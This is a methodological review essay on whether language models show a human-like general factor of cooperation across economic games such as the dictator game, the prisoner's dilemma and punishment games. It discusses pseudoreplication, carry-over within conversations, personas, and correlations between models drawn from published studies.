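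Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, warns that repeated runs of one prompt are not independent trials, because they all sample the same distribution. This is compatible with the calculation above, which takes the model's probabilities as fixed. Given those probabilities, the result of one run does not help predict the next. But for a question about language models in general, all 100 runs are evidence about only one model.

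Arbitrarily paired runs can still correlate if something changes during data collection. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that companies update their models silently. If an update made a model more generous halfway through the runs of both games, the low-numbered runs would be less generous in both columns, and the columns would correlate because the table combined data from two models under one name.

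### Pooling runs from several models

Studies usually test more than one model, and it is tempting to put all the runs into one large table. The result depends on a standard identity in probability theory, the law of total covariance. If X and Y are a row's scores in two games, then:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | model)] + Cov(E[X | model], E[Y | model])

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among the runs of one model". The within-model term, E[Cov(X, Y | model)], is the covariance across each model's runs, averaged over the models. The between-model term, Cov(E[X | model], E[Y | model]), is the covariance that remains when each run's scores are replaced with its model's average score in each game. For runs in fresh contexts, the within-model term is zero, for the reason just given, so any covariance in the pooled table must come from differences between the models' averages.

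Take two invented models. Model A cooperates 95% of the time in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and model B cooperates 20% of the time in both. A researcher runs each model 100 times in each game, pairs the runs by number and gets a table of 200 "participants". On average, the table looks like this:

| | Cooperates in public goods | Keeps in public goods |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | 94 | 21 |
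| Keeps in prisoner's dilemma | 21 | 64 |

The overall cooperation rate is 57.5% in each game, and each model's average is 37.5 percentage points away from it, so the between-model covariance is 0.375 squared, or 0.141. A yes-or-no score with a rate of 57.5% has a variance of 0.575 × 0.425, or 0.244. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.58.

The 200 rows come from only two units, the two models, and the correlation among the runs of either model is zero. The usual 95% interval around 0.58, from about 0.47 to 0.66, looks like a solid replication of the human result only because it counts each row as a unit. The correlation between the two models' averages is exactly 1, but this is meaningless because a straight line passes through any two points, so almost any pair of models would give 1 or −1.

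The pooled correlation also depends heavily on which models the researcher includes. If model B cooperated 80% of the time instead of 20%, the correlation would fall from 0.58 to 0.05, although cooperation and punishment would still be unrelated across each model's runs. If model B cooperated rarely but punished 95% of the time, and model A punished 20% of the time, the correlation would be −0.58. Depending on the two models chosen, the pooled data could therefore show a general factor, no factor, or a strong opposition between cooperation and punishment.

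If each run is treated as a person, the cooperative phenotype would have to appear in the within-model term of the formula, which is zero for fresh runs. If each model is treated as a person, the phenotype would have to appear in the between-model term, and the runs only make each model's average more precise.

Researchers have compared a model both to a population and to a single subject. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, observes that reliability studies often treat one model as a population of responses. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) considers treating the model as one representative agent instead, so differences among its answers are variation within one subject. Treating bare runs as people can't work for correlations across games, however many runs there are.

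### Counting one unit many times

The mistake in the 200-row table is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in a single run. The run is "one experimental unit, observed a million times", so formulas that assume independence will give an interval that is far too narrow. The guide recommends finding the level at which the experiment makes new random draws and reducing each unit at that level to one number.

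According to the guide, that level is typically the random seed in simulations, which would correspond to a single run of a language model. A run is the right unit for estimating how often one model cooperates, but not for testing whether cooperative models cooperate in every game, because another run doesn't add another model.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, cites a formula from survey research for how much this kind of clustering reduces the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

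In the two-model example, n is 100 and ρ is 0.58, so the design effect is about 58. For estimating an average cooperation rate across models, the 200 rows are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Running each model 1,000 times would leave that number at about 3.5 but would narrow the naive interval around the correlation to 0.55–0.60.

Published studies contain nested data of this kind. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games with no persona, a selfish persona or an unselfish one. The one-shot game produced about 600 to 700 responses for each combination of model and persona, but each inquiry contained 30 plays, so the responses came from only about 20 to 23 separate inquiries. Plays in the same inquiry may have influenced one another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a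 stricter unit, which consists of an evaluation prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them. For one of its measurements, counting each response separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

Lin gives the most detailed advice for psychological experiments on language models. He distinguishes the response, which is the unit of observation, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of several models, the prompt condition in a study that varies the prompt for one model, and the session in a study of repeated runs. Lin compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment. The person produces 40 observations but is still one participant.

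He recommends averaging the responses within each unit, fitting a multilevel model that estimates variation both within and between units, or checking the results by resampling whole units. Multilevel models need enough units to estimate the variation between them, and he suggests at least 20 language models. With fewer than about five, he says, the results describe only the language models tested. Didenko and colleagues cite a stricter rule of thumb of about 50 clusters and report that, with 11 to 20 language models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Lin doubts that any single cutoff is safe for every design.

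### All the games in one conversation

If one conversation contains every game, each row of data is complete. This is also closest to the usual human procedure, in which people play all the games in one sitting. The weights and the opening prompt are the same in every conversation, so the conversations differ at first only by chance. The model's answer to the first game then becomes part of the context for the second, so a random difference can persist.

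When a model plays several games in one conversation, carry-over from a chance first choice could by itself reproduce the general factor found in humans. Suppose a model cooperates half the time in each of four games. In every game after the first, it repeats its first choice with probability 0.5 and otherwise chooses afresh. The first game then correlates at 0.50 with each later game, and any two later games correlate at 0.25. If the researcher randomises the order, each pair of games includes the opening game in half of the conversations, so every pooled correlation is about 0.375. A single factor with a loading of 0.61 on each game fits these correlations perfectly. Both the correlation and the loading are close to the human values.

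Questionnaire experiments show that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models, all released by 2024, a 120-item personality test, both with a fresh context for each question and with all the questions in one conversation. The researchers then falsified the conversation record so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option for every earlier question. The models normally chose that option only two or three times in the whole test. With the false record, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

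A shared conversation also made most models more consistent across repeated tests. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave identical answers in all three runs to 45% of the questions in fresh contexts and to 91% in a shared conversation. These figures measure agreement between conversations, not correlation between games. They suggest that such correlations may be hard to calculate, because conversations that all give the same answers leave little variation. The shared conversation also moved the two GPT models' personality scores far from those in fresh contexts, so the format can change the level of the scores as well as their structure.

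Sandhan and colleagues asked models questions about traits in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits. The GPT models' profiles stayed stable, as human profiles do, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted, especially when questions were grouped by trait. For economic games, the equivalent of grouping by trait would be to present all the cooperation games and then all the punishment games. If a model's answers resemble its most recent ones, that order would make the cooperation games correlate more with one another than with the punishment games, which is part of the result the study is supposed to test.

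Lin warns that when a model's answers are very consistent, it may be writing a coherent story rather than responding to each item separately. People may also try to appear consistent within a sitting, and the best evidence against this explanation in human research is that people's cooperation is stable over four months. A conversation can't be tested this way, because nothing that distinguished it from other conversations remains when it ends. The researcher could repeat the games later in the same conversation, but the earlier answers would still be in the context unless the conversation had grown too long for the model to take in.

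Several designs can measure the carry-over:

- **Randomised order.** Randomising doesn't remove carry-over, but it allows the researcher to compare pairs of games by their positions. In the example above, pairs that include the opening game correlate at 0.50 and other pairs at 0.25. A stable difference between units would give the same correlation whatever the positions.
- **Separate sessions.** The researcher gives each game a fresh context and keeps everything else the same. For a model with no persona, the expected correlation is then zero, so any correlation found in a shared conversation comes from the conversation itself. If the rows are personas, the correlation that remains can't be due to carry-over.
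- **Planted answers.** Following Sandhan and colleagues, the researcher writes a false dictator decision into the record, choosing at random between a generous one and a selfish one, and measures how much the next contribution to the public good changes.

Carry-over might still reflect a real, if short-lived, disposition, such as the generosity of a character the model is playing. A model can play many characters, and an early choice might settle which one it plays for the rest of the conversation. Rozen and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking whether a model's answers within one conversation could have come from a single person. They gave six models a 57-item questionnaire in one prompt and repeated it 300 times for each type of prompt. The questionnaire measures 19 values, such as tradition, power and care for others, whose correlations in people form a well-known circular pattern.

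With only the questionnaire and its instructions, the answers either barely varied between conversations or contradicted one another within a conversation. The researchers used the correlations to map the 19 values and measured the map's distance from the human one, where zero would be a perfect match. For GPT-4 at temperature 0, the distance was 0.92 with the plain prompt and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who held a particular value. For Gemini Pro, the distance fell from 0.87 to 0.11. Conversations with the plain prompt therefore did not resemble a population of different people. The models are old and the test concerned values, so newer models playing economic games could give a different result.

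Rozen and colleagues also compared asking all the questions in a single prompt with asking them in sequence, but only for two Llama models. Neither format was consistently closer to the human pattern. Both kept the answers in one context, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the pattern depended on earlier answers.

### Personas

Unlike a bare instance, a persona can carry over between games with fresh contexts if every prompt contains the same profile. The covariance formula applies again, with "persona" in place of "model". Draws from the same persona in separate contexts are independent, but average scores in different games can be correlated across personas, so a single model can provide many rows of data, one per persona. Running each persona several times in each game and averaging the results gives a more stable score.

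Any text that differs between rows but stays the same across games functions as a persona. Rozen and colleagues tried randomly assembled demographic descriptions, short biographies that the models wrote themselves, titles with surnames, and descriptions of a value. The value descriptions produced the correlations closest to those in humans. However, the published list has only 20 of these descriptions, so the 300 runs with that prompt repeat the same 20 profiles many times. Counting those runs as 300 personas would be a mistake, just as it would be to count repeated runs of one model as separate models. A correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.49 with 300 independent units, but −0.05 to 0.72 with 20.

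The researcher also decides how much the personas differ and in what ways. A set of profiles that runs from saintly to ruthless will produce strong correlations across cooperation games, because the descriptions already set how cooperative each persona is. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), simulated populations whose mix of values came from human data matched human correlations between values better than other mixes did. A study of personas therefore needs a reason for its choice of profiles, just as a human study needs one for its choice of participants.

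A persona's human counterpart can be a specific person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) simulated real participants, using interviews with them among other material, and had the simulations make the same five game decisions. Correlating a participant's five choices with the simulation's five can mislead, because it largely measures whether the simulation reproduces which games elicit larger amounts. Correlating across participants within one game measures whether the simulations reproduce who is more generous. This correlation averaged only 0.11 for simulations from interviews, while the participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. Such a persona is a weak stand-in for the person it describes, though the correlations among personas could still have a human-like structure.

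Milička argues that characters simulated on the same model are not independent of one another, and that a result from them applies only to that model, with the same settings and a similar way of choosing prompts. A general factor across 300 personas on GPT-4 would describe how GPT-4 plays characters. To learn whether other models play characters the same way, researchers would have to repeat the study on each one.

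### Models

A model keeps the same weights across games, so it has a score in every game even when each run starts in a fresh context. The differences between models come from training, so prompts don't have to supply them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models on 38 games, including several prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, a dictator game and trust games. Treating each model as a unit requires this kind of comparison.

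The scores are averages over many runs, so they vary much less by chance than a person's single decision. The Miami study's correlations of 0.53 to 0.63, which exclude measurement error, are therefore a fairer human benchmark than the correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 from single rounds.

But averaging over runs removes only one kind of chance variation. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of 20 items. It was right 48.2% of the time with one wording of the question and 76.2% of the time with an equivalent wording. Each figure came from 500 trials, so sampling error was only about four points. Similarly, 100 runs of one dictator prompt measure a model's response to that prompt precisely, but the result may not hold for an equivalent prompt. A model's score in a game should therefore average over several wordings as well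 as many runs.

Models may also differ from one another less than people do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the value profiles of ten models with those of 47 people. On a questionnaire, correlations between two models' profiles ranged from 0.85 to 1.0, while those between two people's ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If models were equally uniform in economic games, the between-model term would be small and hard to distinguish from noise. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) describes a related problem in which training pushes nearly all answers towards the socially desirable end of the scale, and the compressed scores produce a false general factor.

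The models are also related to one another. As Milička points out, developers train them on similar data, and newer models learn partly from text that older models generated. Two versions of a model from one company may be more like siblings, or the same person a year apart, than like two strangers. Human participants also share a language and a culture, but a study can recruit hundreds of them, while the number of distinct models is small. If the observed correlation between two games were 0.40, a study would need about 25 independent models for the 95% interval to exclude zero, and more if it included several models from each company.

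## Cooperation across games when each model is one unit

Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of the human battery of games with one row per model. Two studies each have part of what that analysis would need. Li and Shirado used almost the same games as the 2014 human study, but tested only a few models. Felipe Affonso tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, but most of his games last several rounds, and his published scores don't separate the cooperation games.

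### Six games and ten models

The final version of Li and Shirado's paper, from November 2025, adds a fifth pair of models to the earlier version's four. Each pair consists of a model that answers directly and a reasoning model from the same company, which works through the problem at length first. The new pair is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with extended thinking off and on. Each number below comes from 100 runs, each in a fresh context. The dictator and ultimatum columns show the average gift and the average minimum acceptable offer out of 100 points, and the other columns show the number of runs in which the model cooperated or punished.

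| Model | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 | 10 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 | 10 | 90 | 95 |
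| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 | 20 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 | 22 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 | 100 | 64 | 28 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 57 | 59 |

Li and Shirado don't report correlations between games, but their averages are enough to calculate them across the ten rows:

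| | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.54 | | | | |
| Public goods | 0.57 | 0.96 | | | |
| Ultimatum | −0.29 | 0.27 | 0.10 | | |
| Second-party punishment | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.42 | |
| Third-party punishment | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

When each model is one unit, the average correlations follow the same order as in the 2014 study of humans, but the details match much less well. The cooperation games correlate with one another at 0.69 on average, the punishment games at 0.42, and the nine pairs of a cooperation game with a punishment game at 0.24. The corresponding averages in the 2014 study were 0.41, 0.23 and about zero.

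Only the correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game has a 95% interval that excludes zero (0.84 to 0.99). It is too high to match the human results well. The same two games correlated at 0.13 among the Norwegians, and even correlations corrected for measurement error were only 0.53 to 0.63 in the Miami study, which used other games. The two prompts are also very alike. In both, Option A gives the points away and Option B keeps them. In the prisoner's dilemma, nine of the ten models cooperate in at most 3 runs or at least 95, so the models form two clusters, and the correlation mostly reflects models falling into the same cluster in both games.

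Three correlations are just enough to calculate the loadings of three games on a single factor. A game's squared loading is the product of its two correlations divided by the correlation between the other two games. For the dictator game, this is:

0.54 × 0.57 / 0.96 = 0.32

The dictator game's loading is therefore 0.57, well within the human range. The prisoner's dilemma loads at 0.95 and the public goods game at 1.01, above the possible maximum of 1. With so few models, the loading above 1 may only be sampling error, but a general factor almost identical to one or two of the games isn't the factor that human studies found.

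The dictator correlations of 0.54 and 0.57 are close to the Miami benchmark, but their intervals run from −0.13 to 0.87 and from −0.09 to 0.88. DeepSeek-V3 lowers both because it gives away 49 points on average as dictator but cooperates in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and contributes in only 23 of 100 public goods games. Someone who cared about the total number of points would do the reverse. DeepSeek-V3's behaviour looks more like a preference for even splits, which is easy to see in the dictator game but not in the others.

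Other models also tend to split evenly. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested open-weight models on dictator-style decisions, and most split the money close to evenly. In Li and Shirado's data, the five models that answer directly all give between 41 and 50 points. If nearly every model gives half, there is almost no variation in dictator giving to correlate with anything else, even if the models differ widely in their willingness to help.

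The punishment games don't form a clear group. Their correlations of 0.27, 0.42 and 0.56 all have intervals that include zero, and third-party punishment correlates as strongly with the cooperation games as with second-party punishment. GPT-4o punishes in 98 runs as a bystander but in only 13 when its own partner has let it down, whereas in people both decisions load heavily on one factor. Two models, o1 and Qwen3-30B with extended thinking, produce much of the correlation between third-party punishment and cooperation, because they punish in 59 runs and the others in 81 or more. Without the Qwen pair, the correlation between dictator giving and third-party punishment falls from 0.53 to 0.03, so whether punishment looks separate from generosity can depend on one pair of models.

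Part of this pattern could come from the answer format. The prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the two games with a separate punishment decision all ask for Option A or Option B, and Option A is always the cooperative or punishing choice. A model that tended to pick the first option would therefore seem both more cooperative and more punitive. Li and Shirado recommend that future studies randomise the order. The size of the effect can't be estimated from their data, but the dictator and ultimatum games, which ask for a number, have the only clearly negative correlation in the table.

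### Reasoning and the shared variation

Reasoning accounts for much of the correlation. The five direct-answer models give 47 points on average as dictators, cooperate in 79% of prisoner's dilemmas and contribute in 76% of public goods games. The five reasoning models give 28 points and cooperate in 23% of runs in each of the other two games. In all five pairs, the reasoning model cooperates less than its counterpart in all three games. It also punishes less in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five for second-party punishment. The four exceptions come from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking, which punish more than their counterparts in the other two punishment games.

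Subtracting the average of each model's group (reasoning or direct-answer) from its scores removes this difference. The correlation between dictator giving and cooperation then drops from 0.54 to 0.15 for the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.57 to 0.17 for public goods. The correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and public goods stays at 0.94. So among models of the same type, dictator giving is a poor predictor of cooperation in the two dilemmas.

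Removing the difference between models that reason at length and those that don't seems fair, although the effect of reasoning on all three games could be part of a general factor if reasoning is one of the ways in which models really differ. Li and Shirado chose the models so that half of them reason at length, much as an experimenter might tell half of a human sample to think carefully before answering. The correlations in such a sample would partly measure the effect of the instruction. Also, a model that works out that keeping the points earns more will give less in every game, even if no single disposition governs how much it cares about others.

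Li and Shirado also varied how many reasoning steps GPT-4o wrote before choosing in the public goods game, with 100 runs for each number of steps. It contributed 96% of the time without the steps, but the rate was roughly 60% lower with five or six steps and was 33% with 15. In one five-step run, the last step was about uncertainty and maximising self-interest. In another condition, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect and answer again, which lowered contributions by 57.7%. Although GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, its contribution rate varied across most of the range found among the ten models.

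A model's score in a game therefore depends on its weights, the prompt and the reasoning settings. The Claude pair and the Qwen pair each use one set of weights under two settings, so the table has ten rows but only eight sets of weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning on extended thinking lowered the number of cooperative runs from 100 to 96 for Claude and from 100 to 0 for Qwen.

A model's cooperation score also depends on its partners. In a third experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 repetitions of every mixture from all GPT-4o to all o1. The all-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that a group gains if everyone always contributes, while the all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o began by contributing and then cut back, more steeply when it faced more copies of o1, while o1 contributed a little more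 than it did in all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each, contributions began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A cooperation score from a repeated game therefore reflects both the model's own tendency and its partners' behaviour, which complicates most of the remaining evidence.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso tested models from seven developers at temperature 1 with no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually precede a conversation). He improved on the earlier design by naming the options with neutral letters and randomising their order. The 38 games include cooperation, trust, ultimatum and third-party punishment games. Most last ten rounds, and the prompt includes the number of rounds and the history so far.

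The average cooperation rate across ten cooperation games ranges from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, the models behave similarly in coordination games and auctions. The spread in cooperation helps in looking for a general factor, since correlations need variation. But the paper publishes only one cooperation rate per model, so readers can't tell from its tables whether the models that cooperate most in the prisoner's dilemma also contribute most to public goods. Some of the ten games also have little to do with costly help, such as one in which players decide whether to go to a bar that may be overcrowded.

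The models also did not all face the same partners. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another. In Affonso's counts, 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions after the first round followed a partner's cooperation, compared with 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. After a partner cooperated, Opus cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 69%. After a partner defected, both cooperated about 5% of the time. These figures imply cooperation rates from the second round on of about 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to each move at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, so nearly half of the gap could come from the partners. This estimate may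 be too high, because a model that cooperates more gets more cooperation back from tit-for-tat.

Affonso reports a pattern in trust parallel to the one in cooperation. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest trust index (0.03) and Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest (0.66). This is the most direct published sign that a cooperation score carries over to another kind of game, but the evidence is limited because, apart from these extremes, the paper gives only averages by developer. Across the seven developers, average trust and average cooperation correlate at about 0.1. Excluding Meta raises the correlation to about 0.8, because its only model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, has the highest average trust of any developer (0.59) and the lowest average cooperation (19.9%). Both correlations are unreliable with so few developers.

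Bargaining demands are the other comparison between kinds of behaviour. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. Affonso concludes that demands are unrelated to cooperation because models that cooperate 70% of the time don't demand less, citing demands of 32% to 51% in games between models. But only the 16 cheaper models played one another, and none of them cooperates more than 57% of the time. He also reports that Anthropic's models demand 32% to 41%, at the low end of that range, and that OpenAI's newest models demand more. It is therefore doubtful that demands are independent of cooperation. Even if they were, this wouldn't reproduce the human split between cooperation and punishment, because claiming a large share isn't the same as paying to harm someone.

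The nearest thing to a factor analysis across models is a principal components analysis in the same paper. The first component explains 24.8% of the variance and the second 10.1%. The analysis uses measures such as how random a model's choices are in each game, how consistent they are and how they shift at the end, not the amounts that a model gives or pays to punish. A large first component could arise because some models are more predictable than others, so it isn't evidence for or against a cooperative phenotype.

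### The last round

In these repeated games, cooperation comes closest to costly help in the final round of a game with a known length. Cooperating in earlier rounds can benefit a player because the partner may return the favour, but in the last round the player can only lose by it. Affonso finds three kinds of behaviour, and the examples below show the percentage of games in which a model cooperated.

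| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperate in over half of all rounds, but almost never in the last round, when cooperation can no longer earn them anything. Their average cooperation rates fall between those of the cooperative and uncooperative models, but their last-round rates are indistinguishable from GPT-5 Nano's. Which models appear to have the human trait therefore depends on the measure used, and last-round cooperation is arguably the better one.

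Affonso suggests that the Claude models that keep cooperating treat cooperation as a value in itself, but allows that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. A habit of reciprocating would also produce continued cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 behaves much like tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the last round whenever its partner cooperated in the round before.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, got a different result. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play one another in a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games. In a separate test, adding one sentence to the prompt that told the models to try to get more points than the other agent led four of the five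 to always defect.

### Change across model generations

Affonso reports opposite trends at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation falls from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. This order partly reflects model size, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each have a Mini and a Nano version, but cooperation also falls steeply across the Mini models alone. OpenAI's larger models show no such trend, with cooperation at 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4.

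Cooperation rises across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. But it falls from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperate between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time.

The nearest human comparison is the correlation of about 0.4 between people's cooperation at one time and four months later. The comparison is inexact because a new model version has new weights and is arguably a different individual. A cooperative disposition, if there is one, therefore belongs to a particular set of weights, and a study can't carry a score over from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini just because they share a name and a developer.

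### One model in several studies

Models with the same name score very differently across studies, even though a fixed set of weights should be the best case for stability. Two more studies help show this variation.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each player joined a group with sanctions or one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its project. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent added one token to another member's earnings as a reward or removed three as a punishment.

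Four traditional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and five reasoning configurations between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3, and the best traditional model, Llama 3.3 70B, came very close to that level. No player in the traditional groups contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas 69% of o1-mini's contributions were that low. Enforcement differed, with people punishing 1.66 times for every reward and the models between 0 and 0.88 times. Across the nine configurations, the ratio of punishments to rewards correlates at −0.33 with contributions (95% interval −0.82 to 0.43). This ratio is a poor measure of willingness to punish because it also falls when a model gives more rewards.

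Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B 100 times in each of several games and compared them with human data. As dictators, all the models except Llama gave more than people did. In the public goods game, DeepSeek-V3 contributed more than people did, but Qwen contributed less, even though it had given more as a dictator. As ultimatum responders, all the models except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o accepted as little as $1 every time. Replacing an open question with a list of options changed the result for 55% of the model and game combinations.

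The table compares two models that appear in several of these studies.

| Model | Study | Game | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Li and Shirado | public goods, one decision | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Wang and colleagues | public goods, first round | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | public goods with sanctions, 15 rounds | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Affonso | ten cooperation games, mostly repeated | 31% |
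| Llama 3.3 70B | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | public goods with sanctions, 15 rounds | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Pal and colleagues | prisoner's dilemma, 10 rounds | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Affonso | ten cooperation games, mostly repeated | 20% |

The differences in level matter because the models' ranking also changes from game to game. Llama cooperates more than DeepSeek-V3 in the game with sanctions and less in Affonso's games. GPT-4o contributes far more often than DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Shirado's public goods game, but slightly less in the game with sanctions (69% against 72%). Some of this may come from different releases under one name, and from Affonso's averaging over many games, but the Llama results are hard to explain that way. In Affonso's data, Llama cooperates 14% of the time after a partner cooperates. In Pal and colleagues' neutral version of the prisoner's dilemma,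 with payoffs that Affonso's battery also includes, it cooperated every time after mutual cooperation.

Even the effect of reasoning differs between studies. In Affonso's data, thinking lowers cooperation by only 0.5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperates more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), whereas Li and Shirado found the reverse. In the game with sanctions, o3-mini's contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 as its reasoning setting increased, though the last figure comes from a single run. Reasoning probably lowers cooperation most in a single decision, where a model can easily work out that keeping the points earns more, and less in repeated games, where it can also work out that cooperating is profitable.

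### Comparison with the human pattern

The data contain fewer independent models than rows. Li and Shirado assume that models in the same family share training data and algorithms. If each of the five families counted as one unit, a correlation of 0.54 would have an interval from −0.65 to 0.96. In Affonso's data, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation rates, compared with an average of 25% for random groups of the same sizes. This effect is weaker than his term "dominant predictor" suggests, but taken at face value it reduces the 25 models to the equivalent of about 12 independent ones. The reasoning texts of Anthropic's models resemble one another closely, while those of OpenAI's models resemble other developers' texts more than each other. Affonso's frontier models had only one trial per combination of game and opponent. The two planned parts of his study total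 about 57,900 trials, but the paper reports 51,906.

The table sets the evidence against the eight human results that a replication has to reproduce.

| Human result | With models as units |
|---|---|
| Cooperation games correlate at 0.2 to 0.4, or 0.5 to 0.6 without measurement error | 0.54 to 0.96, but about 0.15 for dictator giving with either dilemma once reasoning is held constant |
| Every cooperation game loads at about 0.4 to 0.6 on a general factor | 0.57 for the dictator game, about 1 for the two dilemmas |
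| Punishing decisions form their own factor | positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.56, all with intervals that include zero |
| Cooperation and punishment are nearly unrelated | −0.29 to 0.60, with third-party punishment closest to cooperation |
| Individuals keep their relative positions over time | the order of models changes between studies, and cooperation shifts between versions |
| The factor predicts cooperation outside the games | not tested in these studies, though other researchers have related the game profiles of 41 models to team performance |
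| Loadings survive changes in mood or motive | too few models to compare loadings with and without reasoning |
| The sample is large enough | at most 25 related models, against about 200 to 1,000 people |

The first row is the best evidence for a structural match, but it depends on how many reasoning models the sample contains. The second row is a mismatch, though the near-identical wording of the two dilemmas may explain it. The fifth row is the strongest evidence against a match, because if models change rank from one study to the next, there are no stable differences for a factor to describe. Models could still have a stable disposition that is hidden by the effects of wording, partners and reasoning settings, but these studies varied all three at once, so they can't isolate it.

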